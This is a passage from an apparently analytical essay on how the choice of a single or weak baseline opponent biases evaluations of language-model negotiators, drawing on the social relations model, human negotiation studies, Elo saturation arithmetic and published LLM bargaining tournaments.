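The same problem turned up later in brain imaging, where researchers show people pictures or words and compare the responses. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* argues that the number of stimuli matters as much as the number of people. Most researchers would object to a study that compared five very different people with five others, but many accept the same comparison between stimuli. Fixed-opponent evaluations have only one opponent, fewer than the five stimuli per group in such a study.

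Clark's argument doesn't invalidate every study with a single opponent. The tutorial *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* recommends treating stimuli as a random sample when researchers want their conclusions to hold for other stimuli of the same kind. A company whose agents will only bargain with one sales bot doesn't need its conclusions to hold for other opponents. That bot is the whole pool of opponents, so the ordinary error bar is the right one.

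In one respect, though, a weak baseline is a harder case than Clark's, because researchers usually pick it for being weak, cheap, or familiar rather than at random. Clark's experimenters drew their words at random, so their errors could go in either direction, and a wider error bar would have accounted for them. If weak opponents tend to favor one style of bargaining, as in the invented example, every study that chooses a weak baseline will err in the same direction, and several such studies could agree with one another and all be wrong about the pool.

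### The social relations model

Psychologists have faced the same difficulty with people. If one member of a team trusts another, the reason could lie in either person or in their relationship. Their standard tool for separating these explanations is the social relations model, which David Kenny helped develop in the 1980s.

Locke's (2016) encyclopedia entry, *Social Relations Model*, describes a team of four in which A trusts B. Perhaps everyone in the team trusts everyone else, which corresponds to $\mu$. Perhaps A is a trusting person ($a_i$, the actor effect) or B is especially trustworthy ($b_j$, the partner effect). Or perhaps A trusts B more than A's general trust and B's general trustworthiness would predict ($g_{ij}$, the relationship effect). Psychologists often use round robins because they can tell these explanations apart only if each person deals with several others.

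The design has to meet a second requirement, which is easy to miss. Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026), in *Estimating the reliability of round‐robin judgments with social relations confirmatory factor analyses*, write the model as

$$y_{ij} = \beta + p_i + t_j + r_{ij}$$

This is the equation for $Y_{ij}$ with different symbols and no separate term for luck. With a single measurement of each pair, they explain, the relationship effect can't be distinguished from measurement error. If A does unusually well in its only game against an opponent, A may be well suited to that opponent or may have been lucky. So a study that plays every pairing once can estimate how good each model is on average, but not how large the interactions are. A study that plays each model against one baseline a thousand times averages out most of the luck, but its estimate of how good each model is still contains the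 whole interaction.

Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM* gives a small example of how this makes people look more different than they are. Six people rate one another, and Kenny calculates the variance of their actor effects. It is 1.77 with all six people, 1.89 when he treats the same ratings as coming from groups of five, and 2.11 for groups of four. The variance rises because, with fewer partners, more of each person's particular reactions to those partners remains in his or her average. When Kenny subtracts the part due to relationships, the variance is 1.31 for every group size.

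A single baseline is the extreme case, with one partner each. If main effects and interactions are unrelated, and there are enough games to remove luck, the variance of the models' scores is $\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_g^2$, where $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of the main effects and $\sigma_g^2$ that of the interactions. The fraction of it that reflects average ability over the pool is

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_g^2}$$

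If interactions are small compared with the differences in average ability, this value is close to 1 and one opponent is nearly as good as many. If the two are equally large, it is one half. How much a single baseline distorts comparisons therefore depends on the relative size of the interactions.

### Evidence from human negotiators

Reviews of negotiation research had long concluded that personality was a weak predictor of who gets the better deal. The studies they covered measured particular traits, such as extraversion, and could have missed a skill that no questionnaire captured. In 2008 a team led by Hillary Anger Elfenbein, a professor of organizational behavior, used the social relations model to test more directly whether the same people keep doing well.

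The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?* describes a study of nearly 150 MBA students in groups of four or five. Each student negotiated with every other member of the group, doing a different exercise with each partner, such as a merger or the purchase of a car. The researchers scored how much value each student claimed and created. Consistent differences between individuals accounted for 46% of the variation in scores.

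That is a large share, and it supports the idea that negotiators have a general ability a test could measure. But it leaves 54% unexplained, and the causes of the rest are hard to separate because each pair met only once, over an exercise that neither student repeated with anyone else in the group. If a student did badly in the car purchase, the cause could have been the partner, the exercise or bad luck. A single opponent would be an adequate test, given enough games, if most of the 54% was luck, but a poor one if most of it came from the pairings.

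Making the same pairs negotiate again wouldn't have solved the problem, because people remember the first negotiation, so the second isn't an independent measurement. Language models don't have this problem if every game starts with an empty transcript. Elfenbein's team used twins instead. *Twin peeks* (2018), an account from Elfenbein's university, WashU, describes how they recruited 124 pairs of twins at an annual festival in Twinsburg, Ohio. Four pairs took part at a time, with one twin from each pair in each of two tents. In both tents, two people sold fictional used furniture to the other two, for cash prizes of up to $20. Whenever two people bargained in one tent, their twins bargained with each other in the other. If the same pairing went unusually well for the seller in both tents, luck was an unlikely explanation.

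In contrast to the 46% figure, *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects* (Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues, 2018) found that the pairings explained more of the variation in economic outcomes than individual differences did. By the formula above, general ability would then account for less than half of the lasting difference between two people's results against one counterpart. For how people felt about the negotiation, though, individual differences explained more than twice as much of the variation as the pairings did.

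The two studies are compatible, because the first couldn't measure pairing effects and didn't rule out large ones. The tasks also differed, in that the furniture sale involved only dividing a fixed sum, while the MBA students could also create value, which may depend more on general skill. Twins are imperfect stand-ins, but that probably makes the interaction look smaller instead of creating it. A pairing effect shows up only if both twins resemble the people they replace, while an individual effect needs just one good match.

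Reciprocity may be one source of such effects. *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners* (2023), a later round-robin study, examined dyadic reciprocity, the tendency of two negotiators to behave alike. If some counterparts respond to toughness with toughness while others give in, the same opening demand will work against some opponents and backfire against others.

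Human pairings may be a poor guide to language models, which are often trained in similar ways. In *SocialGym* (2026), a set of multiplayer games for language models, win rates were within 2 percentage points of what Elo ratings predicted in 21 of 25 combinations of model and opponent group, which suggests that results depended little on the particular combination. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) applied the social relations model to games in which one agent asks another for money. It attributed 47% of the variance to which agent held the money, 3% to the particular matchup and 2% to which agent did the asking. Because the matchup accounted for more variance than the asker, a ranking of the askers against a single holder would reflect the matchup more than their general ability.

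## What changes when the baseline is weaker than the models tested?

Researchers who use a single baseline often pick a weak one on purpose. *SocialGym* lists earlier benchmarks with hidden-role games, in which some players secretly belong to another side. These include LLMArena, which tested models against GPT-3.5, and AvalonBench, which tested them against scripted bots.

Researchers use weaker opponents partly because they cost less. When two expensive models negotiate, the researcher pays for both, so replacing one with a nearly free opponent cuts the bill roughly in half. Automated opponents also save time. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), which surveys how researchers measure the strength of chess-playing language models, notes that collecting enough rated games against people takes longer than most academic groups can manage. Most of the surveyed studies use automated opponents instead,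 typically the chess engine Stockfish at level 5 or below.

A weak baseline also makes the results easier to interpret. If every tested model is stronger than the baseline, every within-pair gap should be positive, and the researcher can treat each one as the amount a model extracted from a weaker party. With a mid-strength baseline, some models would do better than the baseline and others worse, and the point where the gap changes sign would reflect only the researcher's choice of opponent.

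Games between two copies of the baseline then give a zero point, because the gap between the copies averages zero over both roles. In the lamp example, two copies of C that always reach a deal gain $10 each. When A replaces one of them, A gains $12 and the remaining copy gains $8, so the upgrade earns the side that made it $2 more and costs the other side $2.

Finally, unequal matches may be what people will face. Zhu, Sun and colleagues describe consumers using small models on their own devices to bargain with merchants using large models in the cloud. An evenly matched opponent would be the wrong choice for studying such bargaining.

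### Saturation

A model rated 400 Elo points above the baseline should win 91% of its games, and one rated 600 points above it should win 97%, a difference of only 6 percentage points for a 200-point Elo gap. If the baseline were level with the lower-rated model, the same two models should win 50% and 76%, a difference of 26 percentage points.

| Lead over the baseline (Elo) | Expected win rate | Increase over the row above | Games needed to measure the lead to within 50 Elo |
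|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | | 190 |
| 200 | 76% | 26 | 250 |
| 400 | 91% | 15 | 560 |
| 600 | 97% | 6 | 1,560 |
| 800 | 99% | 2 | 4,730 |

The rating rises by the same amount from each row to the next, but the increase in win rate shrinks from 26 percentage points to 2. A researcher who plotted win rate against rating would see the curve flatten at the top and might conclude that extra capability no longer helps. Converting the win rates back into Elo leads would straighten the curve, but the estimates at the top would still be less precise.

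The last column uses a formula from Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, a benchmark in which language models play chess. If a model should win a fraction $E$ of its $n$ games against an opponent whose rating the researcher knows, the standard error of the model's own rating is

$$\frac{400}{\ln 10} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,E(1-E)}}$$

$E(1-E)$ is largest when the two sides are evenly matched and approaches zero as the result becomes certain, so one more win by a model that nearly always wins gives the researcher almost no information.

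A weaker baseline also makes it harder to compare two models, for the same reason. Suppose two models are 200 Elo points apart, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the baseline is level with the weaker model, the researcher needs about 50 games per model. That rises to about 240 if the baseline is 400 points lower, and about 2,200 if it is 800 points lower. If using a weaker baseline halves the price of each game but requires five times as many games, the games cost 2.5 times as much in total.

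A seller's share of the surplus also has a maximum. If the baseline buyer always gives way until it reaches its own price limit, every competent seller gets 100% of the surplus, and a better negotiator can't get a larger share.

In *RuleSmith*, two versions of the same language model, with 8 billion and 2 billion parameters, played a small strategy game between an empire and a band of nomads. Both won every game against a random player, so those results don't show whether one model is stronger. Against a scripted player with simple aggressive and economic rules, the larger model won 76.5% of 200 games and the smaller one 68.5%, averaged over the two sides.

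The two models also played each other, and the larger one won 70.5% to 78.5% of games across four versions of the rules. The Elo formula, applied to their results against the script, predicts only about 60%. Saturation can't explain much of this gap, because both models scored well below 100% against the script. Luck may explain some of it, but the rest would have to come from an interaction between model and opponent. Replacing a hopeless baseline with a weak one was therefore enough to show that the models differ, but not enough to measure the size of the difference.

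The same pattern appears when the baseline is a finished answer instead of an opponent. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had a judge model compare 22 models' answers to 750 prompts in every possible pairing. They then re-ranked the models using each one in turn as the only reference, and measured how well each ranking agreed with the full one (1 means identical order). Gemma 3 27B, a mid-level model, scored 0.957, while the low-ranked Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.827 and the top model, o3, scored 0.818. With o3 as the reference, any two of the other models received different verdicts on only 45% of prompts on average, because most of them lost, compared with 61% when o3-mini was the reference. The result shows that a very strong or very weak baseline gives less information about how models differ, but it doesn't carry over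 directly to opponents that react.

Strong opponents can produce another kind of saturation. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) points out that two-player zero-sum games stop separating models once they all play close to equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. Every equilibrium of such a game has the same expected payoff, so none of the models can beat the others. A weak opponent could then help separate them. In rock-paper-scissors, a model that picks at random breaks even against any opponent, but a model that notices its opponent plays rock too often will win. The resulting score would measure skill at exploiting weaknesses, which may not be the skill the researcher cares about.

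### Ratios to a very weak model

Dividing by a weak model's results can also make differences look enormous. Zhu, Sun and colleagues reported in 2025 that, as sellers, most of their models made about 9.6 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5. DeepSeek-R1 made 12 times as much and GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much. These ratios use GPT-3.5's profit as the denominator, but GPT-3.5 was not the only opponent, since every seller faced all nine buyers. All these models are now old, but dividing by the weaker model's results can have the same effect for any pair.

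Total profit is the sum of price minus wholesale cost over all completed sales, so a seller that gives large discounts is left with very little. The study's sample product is a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and a wholesale cost of $21,596, a margin of 20% of the retail price. For this car, the table uses the average discounts that R1 obtained as a buyer from a copy of itself (6.1%) and from GPT-3.5 (17.4%). It also includes hypothetical cases in which GPT-3.5 gives discounts one or two percentage points larger.

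| Seller and discount | Price | Profit | R1's profit as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, 6.1% | $25,346 | $3,750 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5, 17.4% | $22,311 | $715 | 5.2 |
| GPT-3.5, 18.4% | $22,041 | $445 | 8.4 |
| GPT-3.5, 19.4% | $21,771 | $175 | 21.4 |

The multiple rises from 5 to 21, even though R1's price stays the same throughout and GPT-3.5's falls by only about $270 from one row to the next. At a 20% discount, GPT-3.5 would make no profit and the multiple would be undefined.

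Several other things affect that small denominator. GPT-3.5 agreed to sell below cost in 5.75% of its negotiations, against 0.71% for GPT-4.1, and each of those sales reduces GPT-3.5's total profit. The researchers added up profits in dollars across electronics, vehicles and real estate, so a few expensive properties could matter more than all the phones. They also didn't know the true wholesale costs and had GPT-4o estimate them. If its estimate for the Camry had been lower by 2% of the retail price, the multiple of 5.2 would have been 3.4.

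An error in GPT-3.5's total changes every multiple by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the ranking of the other models or the ratios between them. GPT-4.1 made about 11% more profit than R1 (13.3 ÷ 12) and about 39% more than a typical model in the study (13.3 ÷ 9.6). Those differences are smaller than "13.3 times" suggests, and differences in price were smaller still. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the most and least generous sellers differed by 14.9 percentage points of the retail price.

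Dividing a tested model's gain by its opponent's creates the same problem. If a seller raises the price of the lamp from $58 to $59, the seller's gain rises from $18 to $19 and the buyer's falls from $2 to $1, so the ratio jumps from 9 to 19. The within-pair gap rises only from $16 to $18. Reporting differences or surplus shares is safer, with the underlying amounts given beside any ratio.

### Collecting the opponent's mistakes

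Weak models sometimes ignore their instructions, which is worse than bargaining badly. In the study by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, GPT-3.5 exceeded its budget as a buyer in 6.3% of negotiations and Qwen2.5-7B in 11.8%, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. When their budget was 20% above the retail price, some weaker models paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller their budget when asked, so the seller needed little skill to profit.

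A few such mistakes can account for much of a score. Suppose that A always sells the lamp to C for $54, which gives A a gain of $14 and C a gain of $6. Now suppose that in one game out of ten, C forgets its $60 limit and pays $80. In that game, A gains $40 and C loses $20. The average gap rises from $8 to

$$0.9 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 60 = \$13.20$$

and $6 of it, almost half, comes from the one bad game in ten.

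If C makes this mistake equally often against every seller, the effect cancels out when the models are compared. But a capable seller may provoke mistakes that others don't. In the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, GPT-4.1 as a seller agreed to losses only when o3 was the buyer, which suggests that this happens. Provoking an error is arguably a bargaining skill. Researchers can check for this by counting the baseline's errors separately for each tested model. If the error rate rises with the tested model's capability, the errors are part of that model's advantage over this opponent.

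Even real skill at exploiting errors may not carry over to better opponents. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a benchmark of 50 games played with hands and chips, found that weaker models lose mostly on basic hand strength, while the strongest models differ from one another in hard games where the best action depends on how the deal unfolds. A model could therefore score well against a weak baseline by getting the basics right, and that score would be a poor guide to how it would do against a competent opponent.

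None of this is a flaw if the question is how much harm weak agents suffer. A consumer whose agent pays more than the retail price loses the difference, whether the seller's agent negotiated skillfully or only asked about the budget. Removing such games from the average would hide the harm the study was meant to measure. The baseline should then be an agent that people use, with its usual instructions and mistakes, and the researcher should report how much that agent's side lost.

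The size of the loss also depends on which pair of agents is the baseline. Zhu, Sun and colleagues used two copies of R1. Compared with that baseline, a GPT-3.5 buyer paid an R1 seller about 2% more, and an R1 buyer paid a GPT-3.5 seller about 14% less. These figures show what a user loses by keeping a weak agent when the other side has a strong one. A study that starts with two weak agents and upgrades one measures what the user with the weak agent loses because the other side upgraded. Both are reasonable definitions of harm, but they can give different amounts.

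### Do weaker opponents change the ratings?

If weak opponents favored some models systematically, a model's results against them would differ from what its overall Elo rating predicts. *SocialGym* includes a direct check. Its ten models played 18 competitive games in a round robin, with about 3,700 comparisons of scores per model. The researchers divided each model's opponents into those rated more than 30 Elo points above it, those within 30 points and those more than 30 points below. They then compared the share of wins in each group with the share that the ratings predicted, counting ties as half a win. These are five of the ten models:

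| Model | Against stronger: actual / predicted | Against similar | Against weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | none | none | 68% / 68% |
| GPT-4o | 38% / 42% | none | 63% / 62% |
| Gemma3-27B | 39% / 39% | 52% / 51% | 61% / 61% |
| Gemma3-4B | 38% / 38% | 54% / 52% | 51% / 55% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37% / 37% | 49% / 48% | none |

The two largest misses among the ten models are 4 percentage points each. In a second check, the researchers made separate estimates of each model's rating, using its games against the top three, middle four and bottom three models. A model's rating changed by only 8 Elo points on average.

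This result gives only limited support for using weak opponents, because the predictions come from ratings fitted to the same games. The fitting method makes each model's total predicted wins nearly equal to its actual wins. GPT-5-mini faced only weaker opponents, so its 68% was almost certain to match. The ten overall ratings also span only 200 Elo points, from 922 to 1122, so none of these opponents was weak enough to cause saturation.

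More importantly, the check pools 18 games and several opponents per group. A model that exploits weak opponents in one game but does badly against them in another could show no discrepancy overall. *SocialGym* found that rankings change from game to game; Qwen3-1.7B came last overall but first in Sheriff of Nottingham, a game of smuggling and bribes. The results therefore support using weak opponents of roughly this strength for a broad rating over many games. They are much weaker evidence about a single negotiation game with one baseline far weaker than the tested models.

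### Choosing a baseline

A general capability rating is not enough to predict a baseline's strength in a particular game. In *SocialGym*'s bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split ten tokens, and the player with more tokens wins. GPT-5-mini had the highest overall rating, but it accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half the tokens and won 56% of its bargaining games. GPT-4o accepted 22% of such offers and won 76% of its games.

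Even a random player isn't weak in every game. The median model was 262 Elo points above random play in that bargaining game, but only 10 points above it across four simple matrix games. In two of those, rock-paper-scissors and the Minority Game, random play is an equilibrium, so no strategy can beat it by much.

The researcher therefore needs pilot games, in both roles, between each candidate baseline and the weakest and strongest models in the study. The models' scores should be well away from 0% and 100%. To keep every win rate between 20% and 80%, one baseline can serve models that span about 480 Elo points if it is in the middle of their range. If the baseline must be weaker than all of them, the usable range is half as wide. For models that span 200 points, a baseline 50 points below the weakest would be a good compromise. The weakest model should win 57% of its games and the strongest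 81%, so every model would be expected to beat the baseline without much saturation.

An opponent with adjustable strength is more practical for a wider range. Kolasani and colleagues first had 44 models play 30 chess games each against a player that moved at random. The best models scored at least 90%, so the researchers then tested a selection of strong models against a chess engine whose levels start at a rating of about 250 and rise by 125 each.

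Even the random player was hard for many of the other models, because they couldn't finish a game. Models without special training in reasoning lost 72% of their games by failing to follow instructions, for example by repeatedly attempting illegal moves. If one of those models had been the baseline, its opponents would have won most of their games by default. A low rate of invalid moves is therefore as important in a baseline as a suitable win rate.

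Even a low error rate per turn can affect many games. A baseline that gives an unusable reply on 5% of its turns will do so at least once in 40% of negotiations in which it takes ten turns, if the errors are independent. In *SocialGym*, the share of replies that the game software couldn't use as written ranged from 0.6% for GPT-5-mini to 11.1% for Qwen3-1.7B, and most of the problems arose in a single card-trading game. In *Game Arena*, weaker models made illegal chess moves much more often as games went on, so a researcher who stops pilot games early may miss them.

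A pilot can be small, but then it can only rule out bad candidates. A model that wins all 20 of its pilot games could still have a true win rate as low as 86%. After the full study, the researcher can check the choice of baseline again by measuring how often it produced different results for different models, a measure that Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend publishing.

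## How much do results change when the opponent changes?

A few recent studies tested several models against the same set of opponents, so their results can show how large the interactions between model and opponent are in practice. The task with the most data is haggling over a price.

### Haggling over a price

The tournament by Bergemann and colleagues covered 15,000 negotiations among five models that are now old. Every pairing bargained over the same 600 products, 400 of which had a price acceptable to both sides. Because every seller met every buyer, the sellers can be ranked against each buyer separately, as if that buyer were the only baseline. The table gives each seller's percentage share of the surplus in completed deals.

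| Seller | Buyer: o3 | Buyer: Gemini-2.5-Pro | Buyer: DeepSeek-V3 | Buyer: GPT-4.1 | Buyer: Gemini-2.5-Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 67.7 | 71.2 | 77.5 | 80.4 | 88.4 | 77.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 66.6 | 63.4 | 73.5 | 76.6 | 83.2 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.5 | 50.1 | 59.6 | 61.1 | 73.2 | 57.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 47.0 | 49.4 | 62.7 | 58.8 | 70.2 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.2 | 41.7 | 51.5 | 52.9 | 63.5 | 49.6 |

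How high sellers score depends heavily on the buyer. Every seller scores 17 to 29 points higher against Gemini-2.5-Flash, the softest buyer, than against o3, the toughest.

The ranking hardly changes with the buyer. With every buyer, o3 comes first, Gemini-2.5-Pro second and DeepSeek-V3 last. Only GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash change places, and their averages differ by a tenth of a point, so using a single buyer as the baseline would not misrank them in any meaningful way.

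The gap between the best and worst sellers narrows slightly, from 29.5 points when o3 buys to 24.9 when Gemini-2.5-Flash buys. This looks like mild saturation, since o3 already takes 88% of the surplus when it sells to Gemini-2.5-Flash.

Gaps between similar models are less stable. As a seller, o3 leads Gemini-2.5-Pro by 1.1 points when the buyer is o3 and by 7.8 points when the buyer is Gemini-2.5-Pro. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, since the standard error of each lead is about 1.4 points if shares vary by 20 points from one negotiation to the next. In both cases, one of the two sellers was negotiating with a copy of itself. With the other three buyers, the lead stays between 3.8 and 5.2 points, so a baseline opponent from outside the tested set may be safer.

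Ranking the buyers against each seller produces two more swaps between adjacent ranks. Gemini-2.5-Pro overtakes o3 when the seller is Gemini-2.5-Pro, and GPT-4.1 overtakes DeepSeek-V3 when the seller is Gemini-2.5-Flash.

All of these swaps disappear when each model's score is its average over both roles. The order is then o3, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini-2.5-Flash, whichever of the five is the baseline. Some of that agreement is automatic, because the two sides' shares always add up to 100%, so two models rank the same way whichever of them is the baseline. The other 30 comparisons use a third model as the baseline and could have come out differently, but none did. Counting failed deals as zero also leaves the order unchanged, except for a virtual tie for last place when Gemini-2.5-Flash is the baseline.

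This is good evidence for using fixed opponents, but all five models had the same instructions, which included expert advice on opening aggressively and pacing concessions. The shared instructions may have made the models' styles more alike, and the interactions smaller, than they would be among agents set up by different firms.

The choice of baseline matters more for detailed claims about how a model bargains. Bergemann and colleagues also divided the products into fifths by the buyer's price limit. With DeepSeek-V3 as the seller, all five buyers got a larger share of the surplus in the top fifth than in the bottom fifth, by 11 to 30 points. With Gemini-2.5-Flash as the seller, three buyers got about the same share in both fifths, while o3's share was 14 points lower in the top fifth and Gemini-2.5-Pro's was 8 points lower. DeepSeek-V3's weakness at selling to buyers with high limits would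 explain the first result, but a researcher with no other baseline might have concluded that language models bargain better when they have more to spend.

### Does a training gain carry over?

When a negotiator is trained or tested against only one opponent, its improvement may be specific to that opponent. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to imitate negotiations by DeepSeek-R1. They tested the models before and after this training, against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, with 400 negotiations in each condition where a deal was possible. The table shows the change in the percentage of the surplus that each model captured, counting failed deals as zero.

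| Trained model and role | Change against GPT-4.1 | Change against o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, buying | +19.5 | +21.2 |
| 8B, selling | +16.5 | +19.2 |
| 14B, buying | +9.5 | +11.3 |
| 14B, selling | −9.7 | −6.4 |

The estimates against the two opponents are within about 3 points of each other in every row, even though o3-mini was the harder opponent for the untrained models. Training hurt the 14B model as a seller against both opponents. It got better prices but closed only 49% of its deals with GPT-4.1, down from 97%.

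In a second stage, the researchers trained the models further by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), with GPT-4.1 as the only opponent. This tested more directly whether a model learns tricks that work on only one opponent. But after this training, the models' surplus shares against both opponents were roughly back where they had started, so there was hardly any gain to carry over to another opponent.

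### Dividing the profit from a supply contract

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* seems to contradict the tournament, because it concludes that bargaining power is "relational, not intrinsic". In its 9,840 negotiations, a buyer and a seller agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low.

Nine models first bargained with copies of themselves. More capable models captured more of the possible joint profit, with 98.9% for flagship models, 96.4% for mid-tier models and 91.0% for the lowest tier. The split between buyer and seller varied by developer, and the buyer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models.

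They then paired three flagship models with one another in both roles, running 240 negotiations per arrangement. Qwen3-Max had looked like an exceptional buyer against its own copy, taking 91.4% of the profit, while Gemini-3-Pro had split the profit almost evenly with its copy. But against the other two developers' models, Gemini averaged 66.7% of the profit as a buyer and Qwen averaged 60.2%.

But those averages come from different sellers. Gemini bought from GPT-5.2 and from Qwen, which gives away a great deal when it sells. Qwen bought from GPT-5.2 and Gemini, so it never met that soft seller. Adding the self-play results gives all three buyers the same three sellers. These are the buyers' shares of the profit, in percent:

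| Buyer | Seller: GPT-5.2 | Seller: Gemini-3-Pro | Seller: Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54.3 | 53.9 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.1 | 61.2 | 91.4 |

Against each seller, Qwen gets the most as a buyer, then Gemini, then GPT-5.2, so using any one of the three sellers as the fixed opponent would have given the same ranking. Gemini appeared to be a better buyer than Qwen only because their results were averaged over unequal opponents. A fixed opponent prevents this confounding.

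The table also shows very little interaction between buyer and seller. Two numbers, how much the buyer gets on average and how much the seller gives away on average, predict all nine entries to within 3 points. So most of what looks like an effect of the particular pairing is a difference between roles. Qwen is a strong buyer and a very weak seller. Averaged over both roles, Gemini ranks first, GPT-5.2 second and Qwen last against each of the three baselines.

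The size of a contrast can still change a lot. The researchers also paired GPT-5.2 with its smaller sibling GPT-5-mini:

| | Against GPT-5.2 | Against GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's share as buyer | 37.9 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5-mini's share as buyer | 35.2 | 41.9 |
| GPT-5.2's lead as buyer | 2.7 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5.2's share as seller | 62.1 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5-mini's share as seller | 47.7 | 58.1 |
| GPT-5.2's lead as seller | 14.4 | 6.7 |

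GPT-5.2 was ahead every time, but using the weaker opponent nearly quadrupled its lead as a buyer and halved its lead as a seller. Weak baselines therefore don't inflate or shrink contrasts predictably, even within one game. Each lead changed by about 8 points. If shares vary by 30 points between negotiations, as they did in the study's self-play games for these two tiers, these changes have a standard error of about 4 points, so luck could explain part of them.

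An opponent's instructions can affect results as much as the choice of model. The prompts gave each side a discount factor, the fraction of a deal's value that remains after each round of delay, and told both sides both factors. In self-play, lowering only the seller's factor from 0.9 to 0.4 raised the buyer's average share from 51.5% to 70.9%. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Gemini as the seller changed no buyer's share by more than about 5 points. Two research groups using GPT-5.2 as their baseline could therefore get very different scores if they prompt it differently.

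### Mistakes that only some opponents provoke

Surplus shares are fairly predictable from the two sides' average strengths. Serious mistakes are not, at least in the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues.

As mentioned earlier, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in some of the 200 scenarios where no price suited both sides, but only when o3 was the buyer. Comparing each seller's losses to o3 with its average over all five buyers gives the same breakdown for the rest:

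| Seller | Sold at a loss to o3 | Sold at a loss to the other four buyers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.5% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 9.5% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 3.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| o3 | 0% | 0% |

The choice of buyer determines which model seems least likely to sell below its limit. With o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 is the worst of the five sellers and DeepSeek-V3 is nearly perfect. With the other four buyers, GPT-4.1 never sells below its limit, and DeepSeek-V3 is the only seller that does. It did so only five times in 800 negotiations, however, so the evidence against it is weak. The same negotiators and software produced a stable ranking when models were compared by surplus instead of by these mistakes.

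As a buyer, o3 conceded less per round than any other model, so a seller had to hold out longer or walk away. A softer buyer doesn't test a seller's ability to do that, so a weak baseline opponent is likely to make models look more reliable than they are against a stronger one.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, models in the lowest tier agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of their deals, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and 0.0% for flagships. Most of the failures came from two models that don't reason before answering, GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). Gemini-2.5-Flash, which is in the same tier but does reason, had a rate of 2.9%.

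All of these rates come from models bargaining with their own copies. They show that weak models make costly errors even without a strong opponent, but not how often a flagship could get them to make such errors. The flagships made no money-losing deals in self-play, but when Qwen3-Max sold to the other two flagships, 3 of its 480 deals lost money for one side.

### Predicting an opponent

In the haggling tournament, o3 opened far higher than any other seller, then conceded enough to close the deal, and got the largest share from every buyer. In some games, no strategy works this well against every opponent. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested language models in a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. In each round, the seeker wins a point by choosing the same place as the hider and loses one otherwise, and the hider's points are the reverse. A match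 lasts 50 rounds, so scores run from −50 to +50. A player who chooses at random averages zero against any opponent.

Most of the opponents were programs with known rules. A simple one, win-stay/lose-shift, repeats its last choice if it won and switches if it lost, so a player who works out the rule can predict its next move. The most sophisticated standard opponent, ToM2, predicts the other player's next move by estimating how that player is learning.

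One model that the researchers had trained by reinforcement learning played 20 matches in each role against three opponents:

| Opponent | Average score as seeker | Average score as hider |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay/lose-shift | +38.3 | +33.4 |
| ToM2 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −8.6 | −17.5 |

The model's score of +38.3 against the simple program means it won about 88% of rounds, and its score of −17.5 against GPT-5.4 means it won about a third. If the simple program were the only baseline, the model would look like an expert, but against GPT-5.4 it did worse than it would have by choosing at random. A player can beat the simple program by spotting its pattern, but against GPT-5.4 the player also loses rounds if its own moves are predictable.

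The researchers have no matching results for this model before training, so the table can't show how much training helped. It also shows only how one model's performance changes, not whether two models would swap ranks.

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B lost to ToM2 by 13.5 points per match as seeker and 14.4 as hider. After training on examples of good choices, it was roughly even in both roles, scoring +2.3 and −1.2. Against GPT-5.4, which it hadn't met in training, it was still roughly even as seeker (+1.9) but lost by 14.7 points as hider.

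Capability didn't reliably help against ToM2. Qwen2.5-3B scored −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while Qwen2.5-72B did worse in both roles, at −13.0 and −16.1. More reasoning didn't help much either. As a hider, GPT-OSS-20B made the right choice in 48.4% of rounds at low reasoning effort, 47.0% at medium and 47.7% at high. The larger models lost to ToM2 by more than a random player would, so a cautious reading is that their choices were easier for ToM2 to predict. A study that used only ToM2 as its baseline could instead conclude that larger models have no strategic advantage. Xie and colleagues warn that some of these comparisons mix older and newer runs, which may itself create differences.

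### Deceiving and resisting an attacker

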